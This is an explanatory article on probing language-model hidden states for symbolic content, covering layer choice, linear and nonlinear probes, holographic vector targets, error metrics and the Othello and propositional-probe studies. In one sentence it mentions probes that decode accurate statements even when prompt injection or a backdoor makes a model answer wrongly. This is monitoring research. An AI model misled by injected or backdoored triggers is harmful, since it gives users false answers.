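# Decoding symbolic content from the hidden states of language models: how the choice of layer and probe changes the result

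## What hidden states, layers and probes are

A large language model turns text into vectors of numbers and passes them through a stack of computations that ends in a probability for every possible next piece of text. Probing means training a small second model, called a probe, to recover some property of the text from the vectors in the middle of the stack, without changing the language model. Early work mostly tried to recover one label at a time, such as a word's part of speech. Symbolic content consists of several named slots with values, such as "hundreds digit of the second number: 9", and a probe has to recover all the values without mixing up the slots.

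Arithmetic is a convenient test because anyone can check the answer. In *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*, Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters, questions such as "What is 842 mod 910?" and trained a probe to recover both numbers and the operation. ("Mod" gives the remainder after division, which is 842 here because 842 is smaller than 910.) Their probe was a single matrix applied to the vector of one token, and they chose layer 17 of 32. *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2026) replaced the matrix with a small transformer that takes in several tokens. In his thesis, *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, Dhanraj (2025) reports that the best layers for that kind of probe are around 1 and 2. The language model was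 the same throughout, but both the probe and the tokens available to it changed.

### From tokens to hidden states

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of its vocabulary, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or numbers. Dhanraj and Eliasmith limited every operand and result to three digits so that each number fits into one token. The model therefore receives 842 as a single token rather than as the digits 8, 4 and 2, and a probe that reports digits has to recover them from a vector that began as the representation of the whole number.

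A lookup table gives each token its starting vector, which in Llama 3.1 8B is 4,096 numbers long. Each of the 32 layers then adds something to every vector in the row. The vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. A prompt of ten tokens would leave behind 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers, and a probe usually gets a small part of them. The rule for moving from one layer to the next is a sum:

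$$h_{n+1} = h_n + f_n(h_n)$$

Here $h_n$ is the hidden states after $n$ layers, and $f_n$ is what the next layer computes from them. Each layer adds its output to the hidden states it receives, so researchers call the running sum at one token position the residual stream.

Two kinds of computation make up $f_n$. A feed-forward network (MLP) works on each position by itself. Attention moves information between tokens: at each position it computes a set of weights over the positions it may look at, and adds in a weighted mixture of material from them. In models like Llama it may look only at the current position and earlier ones, so for the token at position $t$ the sum is really

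$$h_{n+1,t} = h_{n,t} + f_{n,t}(h_{n,1}, \dots, h_{n,t})$$

The hidden state at "842" cannot hold any information about 910 at any layer, because 910 comes later in the prompt. The state at "910" can come to hold information about both numbers and the operation. The starting vector for the last token of the prompt depends only on the token itself and, in some models, its position. That vector is the same for every question, so any information about 842 or 910 in the last token's hidden state must arrive through attention.

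The prompt puts two worked examples of the same operation before the real question, so the hidden state at the last token can depend on several numbers besides the two in that question. Dhanraj and Eliasmith record a hidden state just before the chosen layer processes it. Their state for layer 17 is therefore the output of layer 16, so comparisons of layer numbers with other papers can be off by one.

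### Training a probe

To build a probe, a researcher runs many prompts through the language model, stores the hidden states from one layer, and pairs each with the correct value of the property being decoded. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the value from the hidden state. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state $h$ by one matrix $W$ to get the prediction $\hat{y} = Wh + b$, where the constant $b$ is optional. Other probes use a larger network instead of the matrix.

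Researchers divide the examples into three sets. They fit the probe's weights on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions of the probe, and use the test set only at the end, because a probe's score on the data used to choose it overstates how well it works. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) trained 50 probes for each estimate, kept the one with the best validation score and reported its test score. Dhanraj and Eliasmith's test set also measures how well their method handles unfamiliar operations, because it contains addition and integer division, which they left out of the training and validation sets.

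A probe overfits when its error is low on the training examples but higher on unseen ones. This happens easily because probes can have many weights. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 for each number it outputs. With fewer training examples than weights, it can generally match the training labels exactly, even if they are randomly shuffled, so a low training error doesn't show that the hidden states encode the content being decoded.

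Histories of probing usually start with Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio's 2016 work on linear classifiers as probes of intermediate layers. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning published a probe for syntax in word representations. Pimentel and colleagues later argued against the view, widely accepted by then, that simple probes are better than complex ones, and cited both works for that view.

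### One token against all tokens

Their argument rests on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(Y;H) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid H)$$

On the right, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the content $Y$ in bits, and $H(Y \mid H)$ is the uncertainty that remains given the hidden states and unlimited computation. If both numbers are drawn uniformly from 0 to 999 and there are eight operations, as in the training data for the arithmetic probe, $H(Y)$ is about 23 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers can easily hold that much information.

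The hidden states of all tokens after layer $n+1$ are a fixed function of the hidden states of all tokens after layer $n$. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, a function of some data cannot carry more information about $Y$ than the data does, so later layers cannot add information about the prompt. They could lose some, but Pimentel and colleagues show that if every sentence produces different vectors, the hidden states of all tokens together carry exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. For the arithmetic questions, all 23 bits are present before the first layer runs, because the lookup table has separate entries for 842 and 910.

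By the same reasoning, the starting vectors also "contain" the answer before the model does any arithmetic, because the answer is a function of the two numbers and the operation. This is a reason to doubt that mutual information describes what a model has worked out.

The hidden state at a single token position, however, can gain information with depth. The last token's state initially contains no information about the numbers, but attention can bring it in from earlier positions. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the new state at that position depends on the previous layer's states at all earlier positions as well as its own.

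### Whether the last token holds the whole prompt

In principle, the last token's final hidden state retains all the information in the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, such as Llama, two different prompts almost surely produce different final hidden states at the last token. A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output.

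The proof has three steps. The first treats the squared distance between the last-token states of any two prompts as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values with no volume. The second step rules out "zero everywhere" by constructing one setting of the parameters in which the two states differ. If the prompts differ in an earlier token, this setting makes one attention head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first mismatch. The third step shows that gradient descent cannot move randomly chosen starting parameters into the set with no volume.

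The assumptions are fairly mild. The vocabulary and the prompt length are finite, the components are analytic (smooth activation functions such as GELU qualify), the starting parameters come from a continuous distribution, and training takes a finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Someone can still create a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector. A search of trained models found no collisions at any layer among 100,000 prompts, which make about five billion pairs. The threshold for a collision was a distance of one millionth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 halfway up and 0.620 at the last.

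*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theory to every layer and finds the same growth in distances in Llama 3 and Qwen models. But the hidden-state vectors also get longer with depth, and the separation stays roughly level after correcting for length, which is a reason not to take the growing distances as a sign that deep layers keep prompts apart better. Von Strauss also notes that the theory assumes exact real numbers. When he rounded the hidden states to 4 bits, a modest number of prompts collided, mostly in deeper layers, but none collided at 8 bits or full precision.

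The "hence invertible" in the title needs qualifying, because the paper's recovery algorithm, SIPIT, uses the hidden states of every token at one layer, not just the last. It tries candidates for the first token, running each through the language model until the resulting state matches the stored one, then does the same for the second token with the first already known. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with weights compressed to 4 bits, it recovered ten-token prompts without error. By the theorem, the last token's state alone is enough to recover the prompt in principle, but the paper leaves an efficient method to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) instead counts a model as invertible if someone can actually find the inverse function.

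The hidden state at the last token therefore almost certainly contains the content being probed for, probably from the first layer on. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason when a probe fails. That seems right for a state computed from the whole prompt, but wrong for the state at the token "842", where 910 is absent. If the information is nearly always there, we also don't learn that it is there from a successful probe. The theorem only requires two states to differ, even if by just 0.001, but a probe trained on a limited number of examples may be unable to distinguish states that close.

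### Usable information

What a probe does measure is how easily the content comes out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a quantity. Their example is an encrypted message. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, and yet it is useless to a reader who cannot break it. So they fix in advance a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, and define

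$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first expression is the lowest average surprise about $Y$ that any member of the family can reach given $X$. The usable information $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is how much lower this is than the lowest average surprise without $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ can be far smaller, and it can rise from layer to layer because computation can put content into a form those probes can use, as decryption does for an encrypted message. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this rise is consistent with information theory, because the processing creates no information and only makes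 existing information more usable.

For linear probes the definition comes down to something familiar. Let the family predict $Y$ with a linear function plus Gaussian noise of fixed size. Xu and colleagues show that the usable information is then the variance of $Y$ that linear regression explains. Dhanraj and Eliasmith trained their probe to minimise root mean squared error (RMSE) between the predicted and the true vector, and for a target with $D$ coordinates it follows that

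$$I_{\mathcal{V}} = \mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y) - D \cdot \mathrm{RMSE}^2$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y)$ is the total variance of the target and RMSE is the lowest error that any linear probe could reach with unlimited data. The target is the same at every layer, so a plot of that error against depth is a plot of linearly usable information turned upside down. This fits a best layer of 17 for the linear probe on the last token. The numbers have very likely reached that token much earlier, in a form that a single matrix cannot undo.

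In principle, adding predictors to a family can never worsen its best prediction of the content from the hidden states. But real probes are trained on limited data, and a rich family overfits when there are few examples. Xu and colleagues also bound the gap between the usable information estimated from a sample and its true value. This bound loosens as the family gets richer and tightens as examples are added.

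Pimentel and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments. They predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from the hidden states of BERT, a language model that reads whole sentences, and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Their theory implies that BERT's states carry at least as much information as fastText's vectors, but the probes on BERT did no better or did worse in six of the eleven languages. In Turkish, the BERT probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.23 for fastText. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set. They advise always using the best-performing probe, which makes sense for estimating mutual information, but by their own account a perfect probe would yield facts about language and none about the model. They ended by asking for a rigorous account of "ease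 of extraction" and named the work of Xu and colleagues as a possible one.

### Why a linear probe should work at all

The success of linear probes is a little surprising, given how much nonlinear computation a transformer does. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. If the hypothesis holds for a feature, multiplying the hidden state by a matrix can extract that feature.

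Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, derive such an expectation from the architecture. Attention computes its weights nonlinearly, but the content it carries from one token to another is a matrix times the hidden state, and the model's output scores are a matrix times the last hidden state. A feature that later parts of the model read through one of these linear channels must lie in the same directions whatever the context. The argument is limited because the theorem assumes that a linear channel can decode the feature. It does not show that any given feature can be decoded this way, and the feed-forward networks can use features that cannot.

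A linear probe can miss content that the model uses. In one experiment, a two-layer transformer was trained on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded.

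*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from the weak form, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. Days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral in several models, including Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model in the arithmetic experiments. The weak form is hard to refute, so it is little help in predicting whether a new feature is a direction. The survey also finds that the main theoretical results supporting the hypothesis cover only the last layer, so they offer no guarantee for earlier layers such as 17 and 2.

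Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. Nanda and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to predict the colour of each piece, black or white, from the hidden states of a model trained on Othello game records. The probes were 62 to 75% accurate. When they instead predicted whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

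## Writing symbolic content as a training target

Before training a probe, a researcher has to write down what it should output. As the Othello example showed, that choice can determine whether a linear probe works. For "What is 842 mod 910?", the content has seven slots, one for each of the six digits and one for the operation.

### One label per slot, or one vector for the whole structure

The simplest target is one label per slot. Each of the six digits has ten possible values, and the operation has eight in the training data. A one-hot label is a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the correct value, so the target for a whole question has 68 numbers, seven of which are 1.

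This works when the slots are known in advance. For an open-ended set of facts, researchers can use one yes/no label per possible fact. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses 100 such labels, one per object, for texts in which objects move between boxes. Most of the labels are "no". In one example, three objects are present and 97 are not, so a probe that always answers "not present" would be 97% right. The paper warns that such a probe can inflate even its stricter accuracy measure. The results also depend on whether the labels cover the global state of the boxes or the local state of the box in the current phrase. In Llama 3.1 70B, the final token's hidden states do not consistently encode the global state.

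An older approach makes the candidate fact part of the probe's input. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) writes each candidate as a sentence, such as one stating the amount and colour of the second beaker's contents, and passes it through the language model's encoder. The probe then selects the candidate that best matches the hidden states.

Dhanraj and Eliasmith instead pack all seven slots into one vector of 2,048 numbers. The probe predicts this vector, and a few fixed operations then recover any slot from it. Methods for building such vectors are called vector symbolic algebras (VSAs). They use holographic reduced representations, a VSA from Tony Plate's 1995 work. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) uses a related VSA whose vectors contain only +1 and −1.

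### How holographic reduced representations work

The method starts by giving each symbol its own random vector. The symbols are the digits 0 to 9, the places "ones", "tens" and "hundreds", the operations, and three tags for "first number", "second number" and "problem type". Random vectors with many coordinates are nearly perpendicular. For two vectors of length 1 with 2,048 coordinates, the dot product typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.022$.

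Dhanraj and Eliasmith say the number of vectors that fit into $d$ dimensions with pairwise similarity below $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\exp(\alpha d \epsilon^2)$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. This number grows exponentially with $d$ if $\epsilon$ is fixed, but they claim exponential growth for $\epsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. That looks like a mistake, because $d\epsilon^2$ would then stay constant and the number would not grow with $d$.

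Bundling, the operation that combines several items, is ordinary addition. A sum of a few nearly perpendicular vectors remains similar to each of them. But adding the vectors for 8, 4 and 2 gives the same result for 842 and 248, so each digit first has to be tied to its place. This is binding, and holographic reduced representations do it by circular convolution:

$$(x \circledast y)_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j \, y_{((i-j) \bmod d)+1}$$

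For example, binding the slot vector $s = (0, 1, 0, 0)$ to a value $v = (a, b, c, e)$ gives $(e, a, b, c)$, which is $v$ shifted circularly by one place. A realistic slot vector has a nonzero number in every coordinate, so binding sums $d$ shifted copies of $v$, each weighted by one coordinate of $s$. The result has as many coordinates as $v$ and, for random vectors, resembles neither $s$ nor $v$.

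Unbinding undoes this. It is another circular convolution, with the slot vector's pseudo-inverse, which keeps the first coordinate and reverses the order of the rest:

$$s^\dagger = (s_1, s_d, s_{d-1}, \dots, s_2)$$

In the small example, $s^\dagger$ is $(0, 0, 0, 1)$, which shifts a vector three places. Since $s$ shifts it one place, the two together shift it four places, back to where it started, so $s^\dagger \circledast (s \circledast v)$ is exactly $v$. For a random slot vector, the result is $v$ plus some noise.

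With these operations, "842 mod 910" becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
x = {} & \text{n1} \circledast (\text{hundreds} \circledast \mathbf{8} + \text{tens} \circledast \mathbf{4} + \text{ones} \circledast \mathbf{2}) \\
& + \text{n2} \circledast (\text{hundreds} \circledast \mathbf{9} + \text{tens} \circledast \mathbf{1} + \text{ones} \circledast \mathbf{0}) \\
& + \text{type} \circledast \text{modulo}
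\end{aligned}
$$

Convolution distributes over addition, so $x$ is a sum of seven terms, such as $\text{n1} \circledast \text{hundreds} \circledast \mathbf{8}$. To find the hundreds digit of the second number, unbind twice:

$$\text{hundreds}^\dagger \circledast (\text{n2}^\dagger \circledast x) \approx \mathbf{9} + \text{six leftover terms}$$

The last step is to take the dot product of this result with each of the ten digit vectors and pick the digit with the highest score. If all vectors have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, each leftover term changes a dot product by about 0.022, and six together change it by about $\sqrt{6} \times 0.022 \approx 0.054$. The digit 9 therefore scores close to 1 and the others close to 0. With this gap, decoding a correctly built $x$ practically never gives a wrong digit, so a wrong digit almost always means the probe predicted $x$ badly.

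When Dhanraj and Eliasmith applied their probe to "What is 920 mod 895?", the query for the problem type gave a score of 1.03 for modulo and scores between −0.07 and 0.07 for the other seven operations.

In his thesis, Dhanraj builds the digit vectors in a way that could break the assumption of unit length. He binds the vector for 1 to itself, so that $\mathbf{3} = \mathbf{1} \circledast \mathbf{1} \circledast \mathbf{1}$, and builds "tens" and "hundreds" from "ones" in the same way, which puts numerical relations into the vectors. Convolution multiplies the vectors' Fourier coefficients, so the digit 9 has the coefficients of $\mathbf{1}$ raised to the ninth power, and its length grows sharply unless all of those coefficients have size 1. Vectors with that property are called unitary. Unbinding is exact for them, and the powers of a random unitary vector keep their length and stay nearly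 perpendicular. The calculations below assume vectors with these properties.

This method is related to an older one, the tensor product, which McCoy (2025), in *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*, credits to Paul Smolensky's 1987 work. The tensor product binds a value to a slot by multiplying every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other. Two vectors of 2,048 numbers produce a table of about 4.2 million, and binding a third vector of the same size would increase that to 8.6 billion. Circular convolution sums the table's entries along its wrapped diagonals, which reduces the result to 2,048 numbers but adds some noise to each query.

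McCoy reversed the direction of a probe by training tensor products to approximate the internal vectors of small networks that copy or reverse number sequences. He then passed the approximations to each network's decoder to see whether it still gave the right output. He describes the approximations as very strong. He also had to choose which slots the numbers fill, because the 7 in "3, 6, 7" can be the third item or the last. Any training target includes a similar guess about how the model organises its content.

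### Why the algebra does not strengthen a linear probe

Predicting a 2,048-number vector with internal structure sounds more demanding than predicting seven labels. For a linear probe it is the same task.

Let $e$ be the 68 one-hot numbers for a question. Let $M$ be a matrix with 68 columns, one for each pairing of a slot with a value: the first column is $\text{n1} \circledast \text{hundreds} \circledast \mathbf{0}$, the next is $\text{n1} \circledast \text{hundreds} \circledast \mathbf{1}$, and so on. The target is the sum of the seven columns that apply, so

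$$x = Me$$

The matrix $M$ depends only on the symbol vectors, which the researcher fixes before looking at any hidden state. Now put the hidden states of the training examples into the rows of a matrix $H$, with a constant 1 added to each row, the one-hot labels into the rows of $E$, and the target vectors into the rows of $X = EM^\top$. The least-squares linear probe is

$$W = (H^\top H)^{-1} H^\top X = \left[(H^\top H)^{-1} H^\top E\right] M^\top = B M^\top$$

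The bracketed matrix $B$ contains the coefficients from an ordinary linear regression of each label on the hidden state. The probe's prediction is therefore $\hat{x} = M\hat{e}$, where $\hat{e}$ contains the 68 scores from those regressions. If $H^\top H$ has no inverse because there are too few examples, the usual remedies (taking the solution with the smallest weights, or penalising large ones) are also linear in the target, so the same factorisation holds.

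Querying $\hat{x}$ mostly undoes the multiplication by $M$. Unbinding a slot and comparing the result with a candidate value gives the dot product of $\hat{x}$ with the column of $M$ for that slot-value pair. All the queries together compute $M^\top M \hat{e}$. Because the columns of $M$ are nearly perpendicular, $M^\top M$ is close to the identity, so the queries return the regression scores plus a little noise.

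Dhanraj and Eliasmith attribute the success of a linear probe to the bilinearity of circular convolution, which makes binding linear in the value when the slot vector is fixed. Binding does have this property, but the derivation relies on the addition across slots and would still hold if every column of $M$ were replaced with an unrelated random vector. As they point out, binding all the components into a single product would have required a more complex probe. Each of the eight million possible questions would then have its own vector, and no linear map from the slot labels would produce it.

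The probe's matrix maps 4,096 numbers to 2,048 and has about 8.4 million weights, but because of the equivalence, least squares can only use it to do what 68 regressions do with about 280,000. Seven ordinary per-slot regressions would also have given the same evidence about the hidden states, including the evidence for Dhanraj and Eliasmith's conclusion that Llama keeps the two numbers and the operation in a "somewhat separable format".

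Dhanraj and Eliasmith also write that VSAs allow new functionality without retraining the probe, but this cannot include reading a value that was missing from the training data. Every prediction of a least-squares probe is a combination of the columns of $M$ that occurred in training, and the vector for a new operation is nearly perpendicular to all of them. When they asked a question about integer division, which the probe had never seen, it returned a mixture of familiar operations: 0.57 for modulo, 0.25 for multiplication, 0.18 for greatest common divisor and smaller scores for the rest. Regression with a constant term on one-hot labels always gives scores that add up to 1 within a slot. The eight reported scores add up to 0.79 here and to 0.96 for the modulo question, which is about as close to 1 as the query noise would allow. They make good use of these mixed scores by treating an operation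 as unfamiliar when its highest score is below 0.8.

The match with their actual probe is only approximate, because they trained it by gradient descent on the RMSE instead of solving for $W$. The algebra does give them a convenient output vector, which stays the same length when a slot is added and can be queried one piece at a time. They also write the computed answer as a vector of the same kind, so a single injection map can carry it back into the model's hidden state.

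Per-slot labels have an advantage of their own, because they allow a different training objective. The equivalence holds for linear regression, and a linear classifier can do better on the same hidden states. Suppose a model stored a digit purely as a position $h$ on a line, with $h = 0$ for the digit 0 and $h = 9$ for the digit 9. If all digits are equally common, the regression score for the candidate digit $k$ is

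$$0.1 + \frac{0.1\,(k - 4.5)(h - 4.5)}{8.25}$$

The regression gives 9 the highest score whenever $h$ is above 4.5 and 0 the highest score otherwise, so it gets only two of the ten digits right. A classifier can learn the scores $kh - k^2/2$, which are also linear in $h$ but are always highest at the correct digit. Real hidden states are more complex than this, but models may well store numbers partly by size, and a researcher using the vector target can't use the better objective without changing the loss.

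### Reading an RMSE

Dhanraj and Eliasmith report RMSEs averaged over 2,048 coordinates. The values are small decimals, such as 0.03, and are hard to interpret without a baseline.

A probe that learns nothing from the hidden states can still reach an RMSE of about 0.055 by always predicting the average target. This baseline again assumes that the terms have unit length and are nearly perpendicular. The target is a sum of seven such terms, so its squared length is about 7, and a probe that always predicts zero has an RMSE of $\sqrt{7/2048} \approx 0.058$. Predicting the average target removes one tenth of the squared error for each digit and one eighth for the operation, which leaves $6 \times 0.9 + 0.875 = 6.275$ and lowers the RMSE to $\sqrt{6.275/2048} \approx 0.055$.

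The same arithmetic gives the RMSE of some imaginary probes:

| What the probe predicts | RMSE | Digits right, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The average target | 0.055 | 0.6 |
| The operation exactly, the average for all digits | 0.051 | 0.6 |
| The operation and first number exactly, the average for the second | 0.036 | 3.3 |
| A point halfway between the average and the true target | 0.028 | 6 |
| Everything exactly except one digit, for which it predicts the average | 0.021 | 5.1 |

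RMSE and digit error rank the probes in the last two rows differently, because RMSE measures how far the scores are from 0 and 1, while digit error depends only on which score is highest. The halfway probe gives the correct digit a score of about 0.55 and every other digit about 0.05, so it never misreads one. The probe below it has a lower RMSE but does no better than chance on one of the digits.

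The size of the vector also makes the error look smaller than it is. After subtracting the average, each digit slot has nine independent directions and the operation has seven, so 61 directions carry all the content. A least-squares probe's errors all lie within those 61 directions, but the RMSE averages them over 2,048 coordinates, so the typical error along each of the 61 is $\sqrt{2048/61} \approx 5.8$ times the reported figure. An RMSE of 0.03 corresponds to about 0.17 per direction.

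The share of the target's variance that the probe explains, $1 - (\text{RMSE}/0.055)^2$, is easier to interpret than the RMSE. At an RMSE of 0.03, it is about 70%. It can also be compared across vectors of different lengths, unlike the RMSE, which would double if the same predictions were written into 512 coordinates.

### How digit errors compound

Digit error is easier to interpret, but a calculation usually needs every digit to be correct. If each digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a probe gets all six digits of two three-digit numbers right in $0.99^6 \approx 94\%$ of problems. For two ten-digit numbers, this falls to 82%. To get 99% of the three-digit problems fully right, the probe's error per digit must be at most about 0.17%.

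If errors were independent, 94.1% of problems would have no errors, which is close to the lowest possible share. The share would be 94.0% if no two errors ever fell in the same problem, and 99% if errors always fell in the same problems. Dhanraj and Eliasmith report error rates for layer 17 between 0.49% and 1.2%, depending on the digit. At those rates, about 96% of problems would have no errors if errors were independent.

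The average digit error can also hide differences between operations. In the full system, Python code computes the answer from the decoded digits, and the injection map passes it to the model. Bitwise XOR (which compares two numbers in binary, digit by digit) gives a different answer for almost any change in either number, yet the system answered 99.4% of the XOR questions correctly. The model alone answered 6.7% correctly, so it can't have corrected many misread digits by itself. The digits in the XOR questions must have been decoded more accurately than the average suggests. A fair report would give the share of problems with every slot decoded correctly for each operation, alongside the average digit error.

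### Othello and the product of two features

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, with eight layers and 512 numbers per hidden state, on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, written as lists of moves. They gave it no information about the rules or the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. They then asked whether its hidden states contained the board position.

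Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of an Othello board from a model's hidden states. The target had one slot per square, with the values black, white and empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7% at the seventh layer. When the same kind of nonlinear probe was trained on a network with random weights, its error stayed above 25%, so the low error didn't come simply from the probes computing the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

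In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed this same model using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of the colours. At the best layer, their linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, slightly above the 98.7% of nonlinear probes trained on the colours.

Let $m$ be +1 for a piece that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's piece. Let $t$ be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The colour of the piece is then the product $t \cdot m$, where +1 means black. If each player is on the move half the time, neither $m$ nor $t$ alone gives any information about the colour, and a weighted sum of the two doesn't help either. Recovering the colour requires multiplying them, which a probe with a hidden layer can do but a linear probe can't.

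If this is right, a linear probe for colour should detect which squares are occupied but predict the colours of their pieces only at chance. About 47% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data are occupied, so such a probe would have an error of about 23.5%. Their linear probes had errors between 20.4% and 23.1%, so they had learned little more than which squares were empty.

The choice of labels also changes how probe accuracy varies across layers. With colour labels, the accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' linear probes stays between 74.4% and 75.0% over the last seven of the eight hidden states they tested. That result alone gives no reason to prefer one of those layers to another, and might suggest that the later layers do nothing to the representation of the board. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, accuracy rises from 90.9% at the earliest hidden state to 99.6% at the seventh.

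Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses these directions. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the hidden states and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts the hidden state step by step using the nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12 errors. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Mistral. They report up to 99% accuracy at recovering the board without supervision, and very similar board features across the models.

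### Propositional probes: binding names to attributes

The squares on a board and the digits in a question are fixed slots, but the slots in a text such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." depend on which people it mentions. Using a separate probe for every possible statement, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos), would need an enormous list of labels.

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) divide the target into parts. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food, so each text makes six statements. For each domain (names, countries, jobs and foods), they build a linear probe that is applied to one token at a time and outputs either a value, such as "Laos", or nothing. The direction for "Laos" is the average hidden state for that value minus the average over all countries.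 They take the hidden states from layer 20 of Tulu 2 13B, a 40-layer version of Llama 2, because a gradient-based estimate showed that the middle layers were the most informative.

These probes yield a list of names and a list of attributes without any connection between them. For the connection, Feng and colleagues rely on an earlier finding by Feng and Steinhardt that the hidden state at a name or attribute is roughly a sum of two vectors:

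$$Z_{\text{Alice}} = f(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0), \qquad Z_{\text{Laos}} = f(\text{Laos}) + b_A(0)$$

The vector $f$ encodes the word, and $b$ marks which group the word belongs to. Bob has the mark $b_E(1)$, and Peru has the matching mark $b_A(1)$. Swapping the marks makes the model answer that Alice is in Peru. The hidden state at "Laos" therefore doesn't have to contain information about the name Alice, only a mark that matches hers.

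To test for a match they need a matrix $H$ that makes $Z_{\text{name}}^\top H Z_{\text{attribute}}$ large for bound pairs and small for the rest. They could have fitted it to labelled examples, but it would then capture only the marks that occur in those examples. Instead they derive it from the model's behaviour:

1. They move the marks of the two people to their midpoint, so that the model can no longer tell who lives where and gives the correct country a probability of about one half.
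2. They push the hidden states at the names in a direction $x$, and those at the countries in a direction $y$.
3. They measure how much the probability of the correct country rises. It should rise only when $x$ and $y$ match each other as marks.

The matrix $H$ is the second derivative of that probability with respect to $x$ and $y$. The method decodes a text by assigning each attribute to the name with the strongest match.

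Feng and colleagues built the probes from simple template sentences and tested them on the same facts rewritten as short stories and translated into Spanish. They scored the results with the Jaccard index, the number of statements in both the decoded and true sets divided by the number in either. The probes scored within 10% of the result from asking the model questions about the text. When a prompt injection, a backdoor or gender bias led the model to answer wrongly, the decoded statements were more accurate than its answers. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) later predicted the matching person's index directly from the hidden state at the attribute. It reports accuracies of 0.95 and 0.94 on the gender-bias examples, higher than the matrix $H$ achieved.

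Propositional probes use a fixed list of labels, so they find only what their designers thought to look for. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this objection and adds that the probes are therefore far from an open-ended method that could find unanticipated statements.

The match between a name and an attribute is a product of two hidden states, much as the colour of an Othello piece is a product of turn and ownership. In both cases, a linear probe can recover the factors but not their product. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports a similar result in DINOv2, an image model. Linear probes were the worst at recovering which features belong to the same object from the model's summary vector, while probes that used products of pairs of coordinates did almost as well as deep networks.

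The arithmetic target also binds each number to its position in the question. Dhanraj and Eliasmith's linear probe recovers which number came first, so by layer 17 the hidden state at the last token must represent the first and second numbers in at least partly different directions. If Llama had instead copied both numbers to that token in the form Feng and colleagues describe, each as a word vector plus a vector marking "first" or "second", the sums for "842 mod 910" and "910 mod 842" would be identical, and no probe on that token could recover the order.

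## Choosing the layer for a linear probe on the last token

A linear probe that reads one token needs a layer where a single matrix can extract the content from that token's hidden state. Theory is little help in finding this layer, because the information is almost certainly present in some form at nearly every depth. Researchers therefore run a layer sweep, training the same kind of probe at every layer and comparing the errors on held-out data.

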